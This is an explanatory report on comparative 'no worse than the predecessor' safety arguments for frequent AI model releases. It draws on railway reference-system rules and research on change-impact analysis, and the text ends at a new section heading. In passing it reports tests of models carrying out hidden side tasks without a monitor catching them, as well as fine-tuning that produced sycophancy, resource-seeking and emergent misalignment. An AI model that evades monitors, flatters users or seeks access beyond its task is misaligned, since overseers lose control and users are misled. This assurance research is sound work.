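# "No worse than the predecessor" arguments for assuring frequent AI model updates

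## What the argument claims and why developers use it

A comparative safety argument is an argument that a new AI model is acceptable because it is at least as safe as an earlier one already judged acceptable. Suppose a developer spent months testing a chatbot model that is now in public use, and judged its remaining risk acceptable. The developer now wants to release a successor within weeks. The successor was trained in much the same way and is somewhat better at programming. The developer could assess it from scratch, or could show that it is at least as safe as the current model and rely on the earlier judgment that the current model's risk is acceptable.

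The earlier model in such an argument is called the baseline. The idea is older than today's AI, and French railway law has a similar rule called GAME ("globally at least equivalent"). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now has a test for "similarly safe or safer" models.

In this report, a hazard is a way harm could happen, such as a model explaining to a would-be poisoner how to make a nerve agent, or wiping a company's files while tidying them. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, or when someone makes it try. Its propensity is how readily it behaves in a given way, such as deceiving a user. Safeguards are measures around a model that limit harm, such as filters, monitoring and access restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts such filters around Claude Fable 5.2. According to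 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, many of the cybersecurity and biology queries that the filters flag go to a weaker model instead.

A single test result can depend on capability, propensity and safeguards at once. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. On one such test, in which the monitor could not read the models' written reasoning, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, against 49% for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic attributes the lower rate to Haiku 5.5 often declining to try and to the monitor catching most of its attempts. The 6% therefore depends partly on the monitor and on how often the model refuses, and would change if either did.

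### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The baseline is acceptably safe in the context where people use it.
2. On every hazard that matters, the new model is no riskier than the baseline.
3. The context has not changed in a way that matters.
4. So the new model is acceptably safe.

"Context" means roughly who can use the model, for what, with which tools and behind which safeguards. In symbols, let $R_h(M, C)$ be the risk from hazard $h$ when people use model $M$ in context $C$, and let $T_h$ be the most risk from that hazard that anyone should accept. With $B$ for the baseline, $N$ for the new model, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ for the old and new contexts, the argument is a chain of inequalities that has to hold for every $h$:

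$$R_h(N, C_1) \le R_h(N, C_0) \le R_h(B, C_0) \le T_h$$

From right to left, the links are the acceptability of the baseline, the comparison of the two models, and the stability of the context. The logic is valid, so the argument can fail only if a premise is false. It also works without a numerical value for $T_h$, which is a large part of its appeal.

The judgment that the predecessor is acceptably safe may never have been justified. It may rest only on the developer having sold the model for a while without anything terrible happening, which is weaker evidence than an assessment. Or the judgment may have been reasonable when it was made, but people have since learned more. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend, from very low to low because newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing had made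 it less certain. Such a revision can happen without any change to the models in use, and a successor that is "no worse" than one of them then inherits a different estimate than it would have in July.

The comparison can fail because the tests miss a hazard, or because they cover most hazards and the developer writes as if they covered all of them. Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as less capable than Claude Opus 5 on most of its tests. Yet on one part of one biology test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and the still stronger Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic rightly looked further and found that the model struggled to turn those predictions into new designs. Still, premise 2 requires the new model to be weaker at everything that matters, and the RNA result shows that being weaker overall does not guarantee this. A comparison limited to the hazards listed for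 the old model will also miss any hazard left off the list because the old model could not produce it.

A price cut alone can change the context. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), down from $10 for Fable 5.1, and it generates output up to 30% faster. If people use it more as a result, the total harm can rise even if the harm per query stays the same. New tools, new kinds of users and longer unsupervised tasks can have the same effect.

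The argument also depends on a product's safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A sound comparison of Fable with its predecessor therefore proves little about Mythos.

### Three conclusions that people confuse

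In practice, one of the claims "risk has not risen", "the new model is acceptable" and "we may skip some of the tests" can be true while another is false, even though they sound like versions of one finding.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 even though its alignment risk was higher than its predecessor's. The model's *System Card* (2026), the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and risks, rates the alignment risk as "very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". An argument that Sonnet 5 was no worse than the last Sonnet would have failed on this point. The case for release had to rest instead on the judgement that a very low risk is acceptable, regardless of the predecessor's risk. Conversely, a model can be exactly as safe as its predecessor and still be unacceptable, if the predecessor was unacceptable too.

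A developer has to decide whether to save effort by skipping tests before all the evidence is in. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 only automated tests, without the additional tests that involve human experts and participants, because the model "is not at the frontier". A delta assessment covers only what differs from the baseline and carries the rest over, whereas a full reassessment argues that the new model is safe without relying on an earlier verdict. A delta assessment needs independent grounds for each omission. A developer who skipped the expert tests because the model was no riskier, and then cited the lack of bad results as proof that it was no riskier, would be arguing in a circle. There were some grounds in the case of Haiku 5.5, which scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5, on four automated tests related to these weapons.

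Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Sonnet 5.5 makes the comparison explicit. Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most of the company's tests, and Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy, "so the same conclusion applies to Sonnet 5.5". Falling below these capability thresholds is evidence about the model's risk, but it does not settle whether to release the model. The two models also have different safeguards. Opus 5.5 has broader ones, which also restrict some biology research, while Sonnet 5.5 has the lighter set that Anthropic used for Opus 5. Anthropic supports that choice with a separate comparison, estimating that Sonnet 5.5's ability to help develop new weapons is similar to or below that of Opus 5. Using two baselines for one release seems legitimate, provided that each conclusion is linked to the baseline model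 it came from.

Anthropic assessed Haiku 5.5's alignment risk separately from its capability ranking, writing that a less capable model can still pose such risk.

### Comparative and absolute claims

Most of the literature on assurance starts from the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, rather than no worse than its predecessor. A safety case is a structured argument for that claim, backed by evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it isn't.

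An ordinary safety case usually has an absolute objective, meaning that the risk must be acceptable in itself. For example, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of $10^{-7}$ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths, though they offer this number as a sketch and do not defend it. A comparative claim uses another model as the standard instead of a number. It still depends on the absolute claim that the baseline model is acceptably safe, which someone must have judged on other grounds.

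In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted their claims and arguments. They list both "absolute" and "marginal" safety claims. Their example of a marginal claim is that a system is at least as safe as the previous deployed version on relevant misuse benchmarks and consistency metrics. This is premise 2 above, restricted to what the benchmarks measure. They recommend marginal claims when nobody can quantify absolute safety but relative safety can be inferred.

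They also distinguish two arguments with confusingly similar names. In a "comparative" argument, the developer measures the system against a comparator on defined safety dimensions and shows that it does no worse, for example that its misclassification rate is no higher than a human baseline at 95% confidence. In a "comparison-based" argument, the developer infers that a system is safe because it resembles another system that is safe. Lee and colleagues imagine a new diagnostic tool that shares its architecture and data checks with one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface is new, so they infer that the tool is safe too.

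Measurement fails when the tests are too few or target the wrong behaviour, and similarity fails when the models resemble each other in ways that have no bearing on safety. Lee and colleagues warn that analogies degrade as systems diverge in architecture or context. For language models, an analogy can weaken even when the architecture stays the same, because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can change behaviour a good deal. Real assessments tend to combine measurement and similarity. Haiku 5.5's scores on the automated weapons tests are measurements, but using them to infer what experts could have done with the model requires assuming that it would rank about the same in experts' hands as it does on those tests.

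The review also found that researchers frequently make "no worse than" claims without defining the comparator's own assurance status or without setting a quantitative threshold. The same gap appears in one of the paper's own examples, where a new model is considered safe and acceptable because it does as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. As for ChatGPT and Gemini themselves, the example shows only that they are widely used.

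### Why developers use it

The argument still has considerable merit. When little has changed, a full reassessment mostly repeats old work, and few people can do it. Trials with biology experts also take time to set up. A reviewer who has to read a complete safety case every few weeks will start to skim, and may find more problems by reading only about the differences.

The argument also avoids the need for an agreed absolute standard. Developers, regulators and the public do not agree on how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, and even if they did, testing could hardly confirm that a model met the standard. Anthropic checked Sonnet 5.5 for misleading behaviour in about 4,100 simulated sessions. If a behaviour never appeared in any of them, and the sessions resembled real use, the result would show at 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than roughly one session in 1,400. This sort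 of test could not come close to confirming a figure like one in ten million per year. It is much easier to test whether one model misleads users more often than another, because many flaws in the test affect both models alike. Anthropic similarly says that these scores mean more when compared between models than on their own, because it grades every session for every behaviour, including sessions that give the model little opportunity to show it.

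The release schedule also helps explain why developers use the argument. In the table below, launch dates up to 1 September come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Later dates come from *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the Transparency Hub (which gives only the month), and the Fable 5.2 announcement.

| Launch in 2026 | Model |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 |
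| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

That is ten launches in 207 days, or one every 23 days on average. The models belong to several product lines, so the gap between one Opus model and the next is longer, about six to nine weeks. But a company that spent three months fully reassessing each model would still have several assessments running at once, and some models would be out of date before their assessments were finished.

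Frequent updates also mean that the baseline has been in use for less time. Lee and colleagues illustrate reasoning from earlier versions with two hypothetical versions that have been in safe production use for over a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Fable 5, which had launched 45 days earlier. Anthropic had also suspended access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July. That left about 26 days of general use, so most evidence about the baseline had to come from tests.

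## The reference-system rule in French and European railway law

Railway companies have long justified new trains and signalling by comparing them with systems already in use. French and European law allows this, but specifies which systems can serve as the baseline, what the company must do about the differences, and who checks the result.

The French rule began as GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". The 1999 edition of EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, describes GAMAB as requiring that a new guided transport system (one whose vehicles follow a track, such as a metro or tram) carry no more overall risk than an equivalent existing one. French law now uses *équivalent* instead of *aussi bon*, so the rule is now called GAME.

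For urban guided transport, GAME is now set out in article 3 of decree 2017-440 of 30 March 2017. The overall level of safety for users, staff and third parties must be at least equivalent to the existing level, or to the level that comparable systems achieve. The comparison must take account of operating experience and changes in the *règles de l'art*, the standards and technical guidance that the profession accepts. The required level can therefore rise even if the old system does not change. On the national rail network, decree 2006-1279 contained a similar rule until decree 2019-525 replaced it in 2019. Companies there assess significant changes by a common European method.

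### How a French applicant shows equivalence

STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, sets out the working instructions in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the third edition of a guide first published in 2006. The guide is not binding, but an applicant who follows it can presume that the project complies with the decree. The GAME principle applies to every new system and every modification, even a minor one.

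The applicant starts with the whole system and identifies its risks from a generic list of potential accidents, such as collisions, derailments and trains hitting people. It then sets safety requirements for each subsystem and for each interface between them. The applicant has to show that the vehicles, the track and the signals are each safe, and also that they work safely together in that particular place, because every system has its own interfaces and surroundings.

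Next, the applicant shows that its measures meet each requirement. If a technical regulation applies, the applicant must follow it. Otherwise it can use recognised standards, comparison with an existing system, explicit risk analysis, or a combination of these. STRMTG allows the comparison only where no relevant standard exists, although GAME is known as a rule about comparison.

The guide gives the example of a train door that must detect obstacles, such as a passenger's arm. The door complies with EN 14752, the standard for train doors, so the applicant files proof of compliance and closes the item without comparing the door with anything else. If the door used a new kind of sensor that the standard did not cover, the applicant could look for a similar line where such doors were already in service.

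STRMTG calls this second route an *approche par écarts*, an approach by deviations. It is very close to a delta assessment because it aims to avoid repeating existing safety demonstrations. The state's inspectors must accept the reference system, the existing system that sets the standard. The applicant must know that system's configuration and limits of use thoroughly. It must also list every deviation, including differences in operation and maintenance, and justify its belief that the list is complete. It then assesses each deviation and adds measures if necessary.

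Completeness is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet, because the applicant must give reasons for thinking that there are no differences beyond those it has listed. The safety file must also describe the new system in full, not just its differences from the reference system, and include safety evidence for the reference system. A developer who documented only what had changed since its last AI model would not meet these requirements.

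The choice of reference system has rules of its own:

- It must have been in service for at least two years with favourable experience, meaning that no accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect.
- It must be comparable in function and operating conditions. An applicant normally compares a metro with a metro and a tram with a tram.
- It must be in France or, failing that, in another EU country or a state with equivalent rules. The French authorities decide case by case on a foreign system that lacks a recognised independent evaluation.
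- The applicant must identify where current standards differ from those that the reference system met, and either close each gap or justify it.

STRMTG says that showing a new system is equivalent to an unsatisfactory one cannot justify putting the new one into service. It also doubts that comparing systems always makes sense for trams in city streets, because traffic, speeds and road users vary so much from site to site. An applicant can use experience of a specific risk in a specific layout, but must still follow the regulations or relevant standards.

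STRMTG further restricts what the applicant may count as the existing level of safety. A new tram line may save lives by taking people out of their cars, but STRMTG excludes such gains from the comparison because including them would lower the safety of future systems. An AI developer would break the same rule by arguing that its risky new model is acceptable because its users would otherwise choose a rival's riskier one. STRMTG also limits how far a gain on one hazard may offset a loss on another.

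For projects that need authorisation, an approved or accredited body evaluates how the applicant plans to demonstrate safety, and the state approves the safety files. The applicant has to name its reference system when it chooses its method of demonstration, early in the project. This makes it harder to wait for the results and then pick a baseline that favours the new system.

### Three ways to accept a risk in European law

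*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, as amended in 2015, sets out the common safety method for changes to the railway system. The "proposer", usually a railway company or a manufacturer, decides whether a change is significant. If it is, the proposer defines the system and identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards. It then shows that the risks are acceptable in one or more of three ways: applying codes of practice (written rules that are known to control a hazard), comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The independent assessor may not require the proposer to use a particular one. The French guide puts standards before comparison, but the regulation does not.

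A reference system has to meet four conditions. First, its safety level has proved acceptable in use, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the proposer wants to make the change. Second, its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system. Third, it is used under similar operating conditions, and fourth, under similar environmental conditions.

The reference system must be one that would still qualify for approval. An old carriage may legally stay in service for years after the rules for new carriages have become stricter, but it cannot serve as the baseline for a new one. For AI models, the corresponding test would be whether the developer would approve the predecessor today, given what it has learned since the release.

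If all four conditions hold, the proposer may treat the risks from hazards that the reference system covers as acceptable. It may also limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and finding deviations from it. This acceptance does not extend to new hazards.

Where the new system deviates from the reference, the proposer must use a different reference system, a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate to show that the new system is still at least as safe. If it cannot show this, it must find additional safety measures for the deviations, using codes of practice or explicit risk estimation.

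Suppose a freight company wants to drive its trains remotely, from a control room. Its locomotives have run on the same lines for years with drivers in the cab, so it uses that operation as its reference system. Some hazards, such as a bridge collapsing under the train's weight, are much the same as before. But the company also has to list how remote driving deviates from the reference system. The video reaches the driver with a delay, the radio link can fail or be attacked, and the driver can no longer feel a rough ride or smell an overheated brake.

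The sensations lost when the driver leaves the cab are easy to overlook because no one designed them as a safety function. A driver in the cab might have noticed a damaged wheel from the vibration. If so, the present operation's good record with damaged wheels depended partly on drivers feeling that vibration, and the company can't assume the new operation will match it, even with the same wheels. The company could add a sensor, or estimate how often drivers used to catch such damage and what happens when nobody does.

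For the radio equipment, the company might have to estimate the risk explicitly. The European Commission sets design targets for failures of technical functions. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the company does not have to reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most $10^{-9}$ times per operating hour, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous operation. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is $10^{-7}$ per hour. If a separate system would stop the train before it passed a red signal, the company may use a less demanding target, as long as it can show the same level of safety.

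Besides meeting the numerical target, the company must control systematic faults, meaning errors in specification, design, manufacturing, installation, operation or maintenance, by following safety and quality processes defined in recognised standards. A systematic failure occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs. A prompt that reliably gets past a chatbot's refusals fits this description well, and most of what worries people about AI models is closer to this than to a worn-out component. Developers of large language models have no equally settled standards for preventing such faults.

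The independent assessor, which the regulation calls an assessment body, examines both how the proposer applied the process and whether the results are suitable. It can belong to the proposer's own organisation if it meets the independence and competence requirements. The proposer can disagree with the assessor's conclusions but must justify and document any disagreement. Finally, the proposer declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level.

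In practice the assessor's check can be less thorough than this suggests. *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025), a document of the EU Agency for Railways, reports a complaint by the railway association CER that assessors often judge in their reports whether the proposer followed the method correctly but say too little about the results. A developer could likewise follow its release procedure perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

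### Which changes count as significant

The full European process applies only to significant changes. If a change has no impact on safety, the proposer does not need to follow the process. If it has some impact, the proposer uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether it is significant, unless the country has its own notified rule. The right-hand column below applies the criteria to an AI model update, which the regulation does not cover.

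| Criterion | What the proposer considers | For an AI model update |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, given the barriers outside the system | Potentially catastrophic for the most capable models |
| Novelty | What is new to the industry or to the company | Sometimes hard to know before testing, since training can produce abilities nobody planned |
| Complexity | How complex the change is | High after retraining, which can affect any behaviour |
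| Monitoring | Whether the company would be unable to monitor the change and intervene | Possible on the developer's servers, much harder with downloaded copies |
| Reversibility | Whether the company would be unable to return to the earlier system | Easy to reverse on the developer's servers, practically impossible once the model is public |
| Additionality | All recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged not significant | Depends on whether the developer kept track of earlier updates |

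The additionality criterion exists because a company could otherwise split a large change into small ones. For example, a company might lengthen the interval between brake inspections by a week, then switch to slightly cheaper brake pads, and later raise the speed limit a little on one line. When it assesses the new speed limit, it must consider all three changes together, because small losses of safety can add up.

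The wording leaves plenty of room for judgement. The regulation does not define "recent" or set an amount of accumulated change that would automatically make the next change significant. Additionality is one of six criteria, and the proposer decides how to weigh them. Assessing it also depends on good records of earlier changes. Still, the law requires the proposer to look back beyond the immediately preceding version.

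The French decree on guided transport instead requires its heavier procedure for "substantial" modifications, meaning those that alter the safety demonstration in the system's file. If there is no such file, a modification is substantial when it notably changes the system's safety functions or requires new technology. Checking whether a change alters the safety demonstration seems to suit AI better than measuring how much of a model has changed. Brief fine-tuning could invalidate the reason for believing that a model refuses dangerous requests, while a large improvement in its Portuguese might leave that reason intact. But a developer can apply this test only if it has written down why it thought the old model was safe.

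The European threshold also gives proposers an incentive to keep changes below it. According to Michiels and Spanhoff, proposers judge fewer than 5% of changes to be significant. The figure comes from a 2017 survey with few respondents, though the agency considers its conclusions still mostly valid. Some of the remaining changes were surely minor, but the agency also finds that proposers tend to concentrate on showing that a change is not significant instead of properly assessing its risks, often because the full process takes money and time. Avoiding that process should not spare them a proper risk assessment, since they already need one to show that a safety-relevant change is not significant.

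One option in the agency's document is to involve the independent assessor periodically, perhaps once a year, instead of only when a company admits that a change is significant. If that option gets too little support, the document suggests clearer guidance on the criteria, without numerical thresholds. The revision has only just begun. According to Transportstyrelsen's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), a Swedish government report on the EU's railway committee, the committee backed a mandate for the revision by consensus on 24 June 2026. The mandate includes clearer definitions of significant and non-significant changes. The 2013 regulation continues to apply until a new text replaces it.

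### Two rules that need no predecessor

British and German engineers have traditionally used other rules. Under the British rule, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A new train can therefore fail this test even if it is as safe as the old one, because the company did not make a cheap improvement. The German rule, MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality"), starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, children aged about 5 to 15, which is taken to be $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per year. A technical system may add only a small fraction of that, usually $10^{-5}$ deaths per person per year. GAME is easier to apply than either when a good reference system exists. However, it can let a company skip an affordable improvement, although the duty to take account of new standards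 corrects some of that.

### When no acceptable reference system exists

France also applies GAME to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles on fixed routes. This is a closer parallel to AI than a metro is, because the technology is new and software makes the driving decisions. STRMTG's current guide, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (November 2025), now covers goods vehicles as well as passenger services.

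To use comparison, a company needs a reference system with at least two years of service and a good record. The reference must normally be another automated road system. An innovative vehicle may have no such reference, in which case the transport code allows a specific safety study instead. STRMTG requires a detailed risk analysis in such cases, and a company may also choose one when a reference system exists.

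The company first describes the vehicle's functions, the states in which it is safe, such as being parked away from traffic, and how it can reach them when something goes wrong. It then looks for hazards by working back from dangerous situations to their possible causes and by asking what would happen if each function failed. For every hazard, it estimates the consequences and chooses measures to reduce the risk, taking into account that there may be no driver or other staff on board to help.

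For some hazards, the company can use a recognised standard from another field, such as the railway fire protection rules that STRMTG gives as an example. The company has to show that the standard covers the same hazard in the new setting and that its assumptions still hold there. For instance, a standard for fires on trains might assume that staff will lead the passengers out, and would then need an addition for a bus without staff.

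If no outside standard fits, the company needs an explicit safety target based on accident statistics and experience with other kinds of transport already in service. The target can be numerical, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre for each level of severity. STRMTG requires a safety margin because the technology is new and the public is sensitive to accidents with driverless vehicles. Finally, the company divides the target among the vehicle's functions and components.

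Comparison still plays a role here, but a weaker one. Accident figures for buses, for example, help to set the level of safety that a driverless shuttle has to reach, but they don't show that the shuttle reaches it. The company also cannot reuse the buses' safety evidence as it could under the approach by deviations. Without a good baseline, the target has to include a safety margin, which makes it stricter for the new system. An AI developer in the same position would have to do a full reassessment and aim for a higher level of safety than the old accident figures alone would imply.

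The analysis has to cover functional limitations as well as breakdowns. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025), a companion guide with detailed inputs for the analysis, defines a malfunction as a wrong response by the system, whether a part has failed or the system meets conditions that its functions cannot handle. A camera that stops working is a failed part, while a working camera whose software does not recognise a child in a carnival costume would be a functional limitation. Nearly all harmful answers from chatbots are functional limitations, since the computers that produce them are working normally.

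STRMTG requires a company to demonstrate equivalence for the entire transport system, including the route and the operating rules, even if it changes only one component. However, if a modification leaves the safety evaluation unchanged, an analysis showing this is enough. Each new route also needs its own safety analysis, so a vehicle that is safe on a quiet campus does not automatically qualify for a town centre.

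### What an AI model lacks

A requirement of two years of service would disqualify every recent AI baseline. None of the ten Claude releases between April and November 2026 could serve as a French reference system before April 2028. Calendar time is a crude measure, though, because a popular chatbot can have more conversations in a month than a tram line makes journeys in decades. A few weeks of use might be enough to reveal frequent and visible faults, but would reveal much less about rare harms or harms that nobody reports. Tram drivers report near-accidents, but someone who gets useful help with a weapon from a chatbot has a strong reason not to report it.

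Waiting for a model to build up a record would not solve the problem either. A metro that opened two years ago still does the same job as one that opens today, so it can be both well proven and similar. A two-year-old language model has a long record, but it is so much weaker than a new one that the comparison would fail the requirement of similar functions. Last month's model is similar enough but has hardly been proven in use, so AI developers have to trade one condition against the other, which railway companies mostly don't have to do.

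A language model's functions are also less stable. A door's designers know in advance that it will open, close and detect obstacles, but a language model can acquire abilities that its developer never specified, and it can take on new functions when users connect it to new tools. The developer then has to establish what the new system does before listing how it deviates from the old one.

Railway hazards are also well known from a long history of accidents, and the same kinds recur, so STRMTG can publish a generic list. Its GAME guides leave out vandalism and suspicious packages, and it treats cybersecurity for automated vehicles in a separate analysis. GAME was therefore never meant to assess the risk from people who want to do harm, which is a large part of the risk from AI. Unlike mechanical faults, attackers study a model's safeguards and find new ways around them, so a good safety record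 can quickly become out of date.

The independent assessor is the easiest of these features to adopt for AI. In the releases described earlier, Anthropic chose the baseline, made the comparison and drew the conclusion itself. An outside body could check all three steps even though AI models are less stable than trains. Railway experience suggests that the assessor's involvement should not depend on the developer declaring an update significant. With a new model every few weeks, a standing assessor who can examine any release would probably work better, and could also keep the record of small changes that additionality requires.

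## Working out what changed and which old evidence still applies

The French railway guide lets applicants reuse safety evidence from an existing system only if they list and assess every difference between it and the new one. Software engineers call this change-impact analysis. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), a study of engineers who build industrial control systems, defines it as identifying what a change might affect, or estimating what engineers must modify to make the change. The analysis is often hard because the systems are large and complex. For an AI developer, it determines which tests a delta assessment can leave out.

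### Tracing a change to the evidence

Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021), in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*, give a formal version of one such analysis. It needs the old system, the new system, a list of what engineers added, deleted or modified, and the old safety case. It also needs trace links, each of which connects a part of the system to a claim or piece of evidence that depends on it. The algorithm then works as follows:

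1. It finds every part of the system that the changes could affect, including parts that nobody edited.
2. It follows the trace links from those parts into the safety case and marks whatever it reaches "recheck". Anything linked to a deleted part gets the mark "revise", because its wording may refer to something that no longer exists.
3. It follows the dependencies inside the safety case, so a claim that rests on doubtful evidence also gets the mark "recheck".
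4. It marks everything else "reuse".

Their example is a system that warns drivers who drift out of their lane, with either a sound or a visual signal. If engineers modify the visual warning, they have to recheck the two safety goals linked to it and the three pieces of evidence that support those goals, but only for cars that have the visual warning.

For AI models, simpler labels are enough. An assessor keeps evidence that still holds for the new model and repeats any test that still makes sense but might now give a different result. Evidence is void if it no longer applies to the new model and cannot simply be rerun.

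The algorithm labels as "Reuse" whatever remains after it has followed all the links. It therefore gives the same label to a claim that is independent of the change and a claim whose link somebody forgot to record. Shahin and colleagues used a computer to prove that their extension of the algorithm to product families gives the right results, but such a proof cannot supply a missing link.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes recording the inputs used to produce each piece of evidence, along with their version numbers, so that software can flag the evidence when an input has a newer version. In the paper's example, a fuel gauge for heavy vehicles, an earlier analysis showed that the gauge's processes couldn't get stuck reacting to one another. If engineers merge two of those processes, the software flags the analysis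 because it used the old design.

Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had not built the tool, but the idea applies easily to language models. For a test of a language model, the list would include the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the system prompt (standing instructions that come before each conversation), the safeguards, the tools and the grader. Any further training produces a new version of the weights, so the tool would flag almost every behavioural test.

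When an assessor can't tell whether evidence still holds, they can fall back on checking again. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) treats checking a property from scratch as the worst case of this kind of analysis. Rechecking takes time but does not weaken the safety case.

### Why this is harder for a neural network

Engineers divide conventional software into components so that they can change one without disturbing the others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this separation using interface contracts, which specify the behaviour that other components rely on. An update that preserves a component's contract may need only local checks, while one that changes the boundary between components may invalidate several claims.

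A language model has no comparable internal boundaries. Many of the same weights help it write a spreadsheet formula and refuse to help with a poisoning, and nobody can yet reliably link particular weights to particular claims. A strict assessor would therefore have to link all the weights to every behavioural claim, and the algorithm would then mark all those claims for rechecking. A developer who skips some of the tests is assuming that the training didn't change the behaviours they cover.

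*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) shows how such a bet can fail. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer style with the same content, as described in their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They then asked the original and the warm models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

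The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. But the models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who reran only those tests would have concluded that most of the warm models were no worse.

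Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Depending on the test, these models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher. The amount of training was the same, so the difference must come from the content of the training. The small size of an update is therefore a weak reason for keeping old evidence.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

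*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports another side effect that was easy to miss. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He then tested behaviour unrelated to medicine, such as whether a model declines chances to gain more resources or access than its task needs. He tested one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, both with and without step-by-step reasoning before its answers.

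| Share of harmful answers in training | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 50% | −1 point | −15 points |
| 75% | −1 point | −30 points |
| 100% | −12 points | −43 points |

The table shows the change in how often Qwen declined such chances, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. At 75%, the model looked unharmed with reasoning on, but the same weights behaved much worse with it off. Every test result should therefore list the reasoning setting among its inputs. Tests run with reasoning on give a developer no evidence about a cheaper version sold with it off.

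No careful developer would knowingly use training data that is three-quarters wrong, and both models are tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about a frontier release from the sizes of these effects. Training only on correct advice barely changed this behaviour (97%, against 96% for the unmodified model). Any fine-tuning can have side effects, but it doesn't always.

Reading the new training data won't always reveal changes in a model's behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds on an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, even though a reviewer comparing the two sets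 of code would have found almost no difference.

The 2026 paper also suggests that researchers may be able to find the missing links. Its experiments found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that carried the bad behaviour across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. If researchers could find such links routinely, an assessor might have grounds for saying that an update did not affect a behaviour.

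*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) instead restricts the update so that the old evidence stays valid. The method computes a region of weight values within which the model provably keeps a specified level of performance, and moves any proposed update back into that region. There is a trade-off, because a region containing only the old weights preserves the old performance but allows no update. The guarantee also covers only what someone has specified, such as accuracy on an earlier task, and nobody has a specification of "does not deceive users" that would work here.

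### What carries over in four kinds of update

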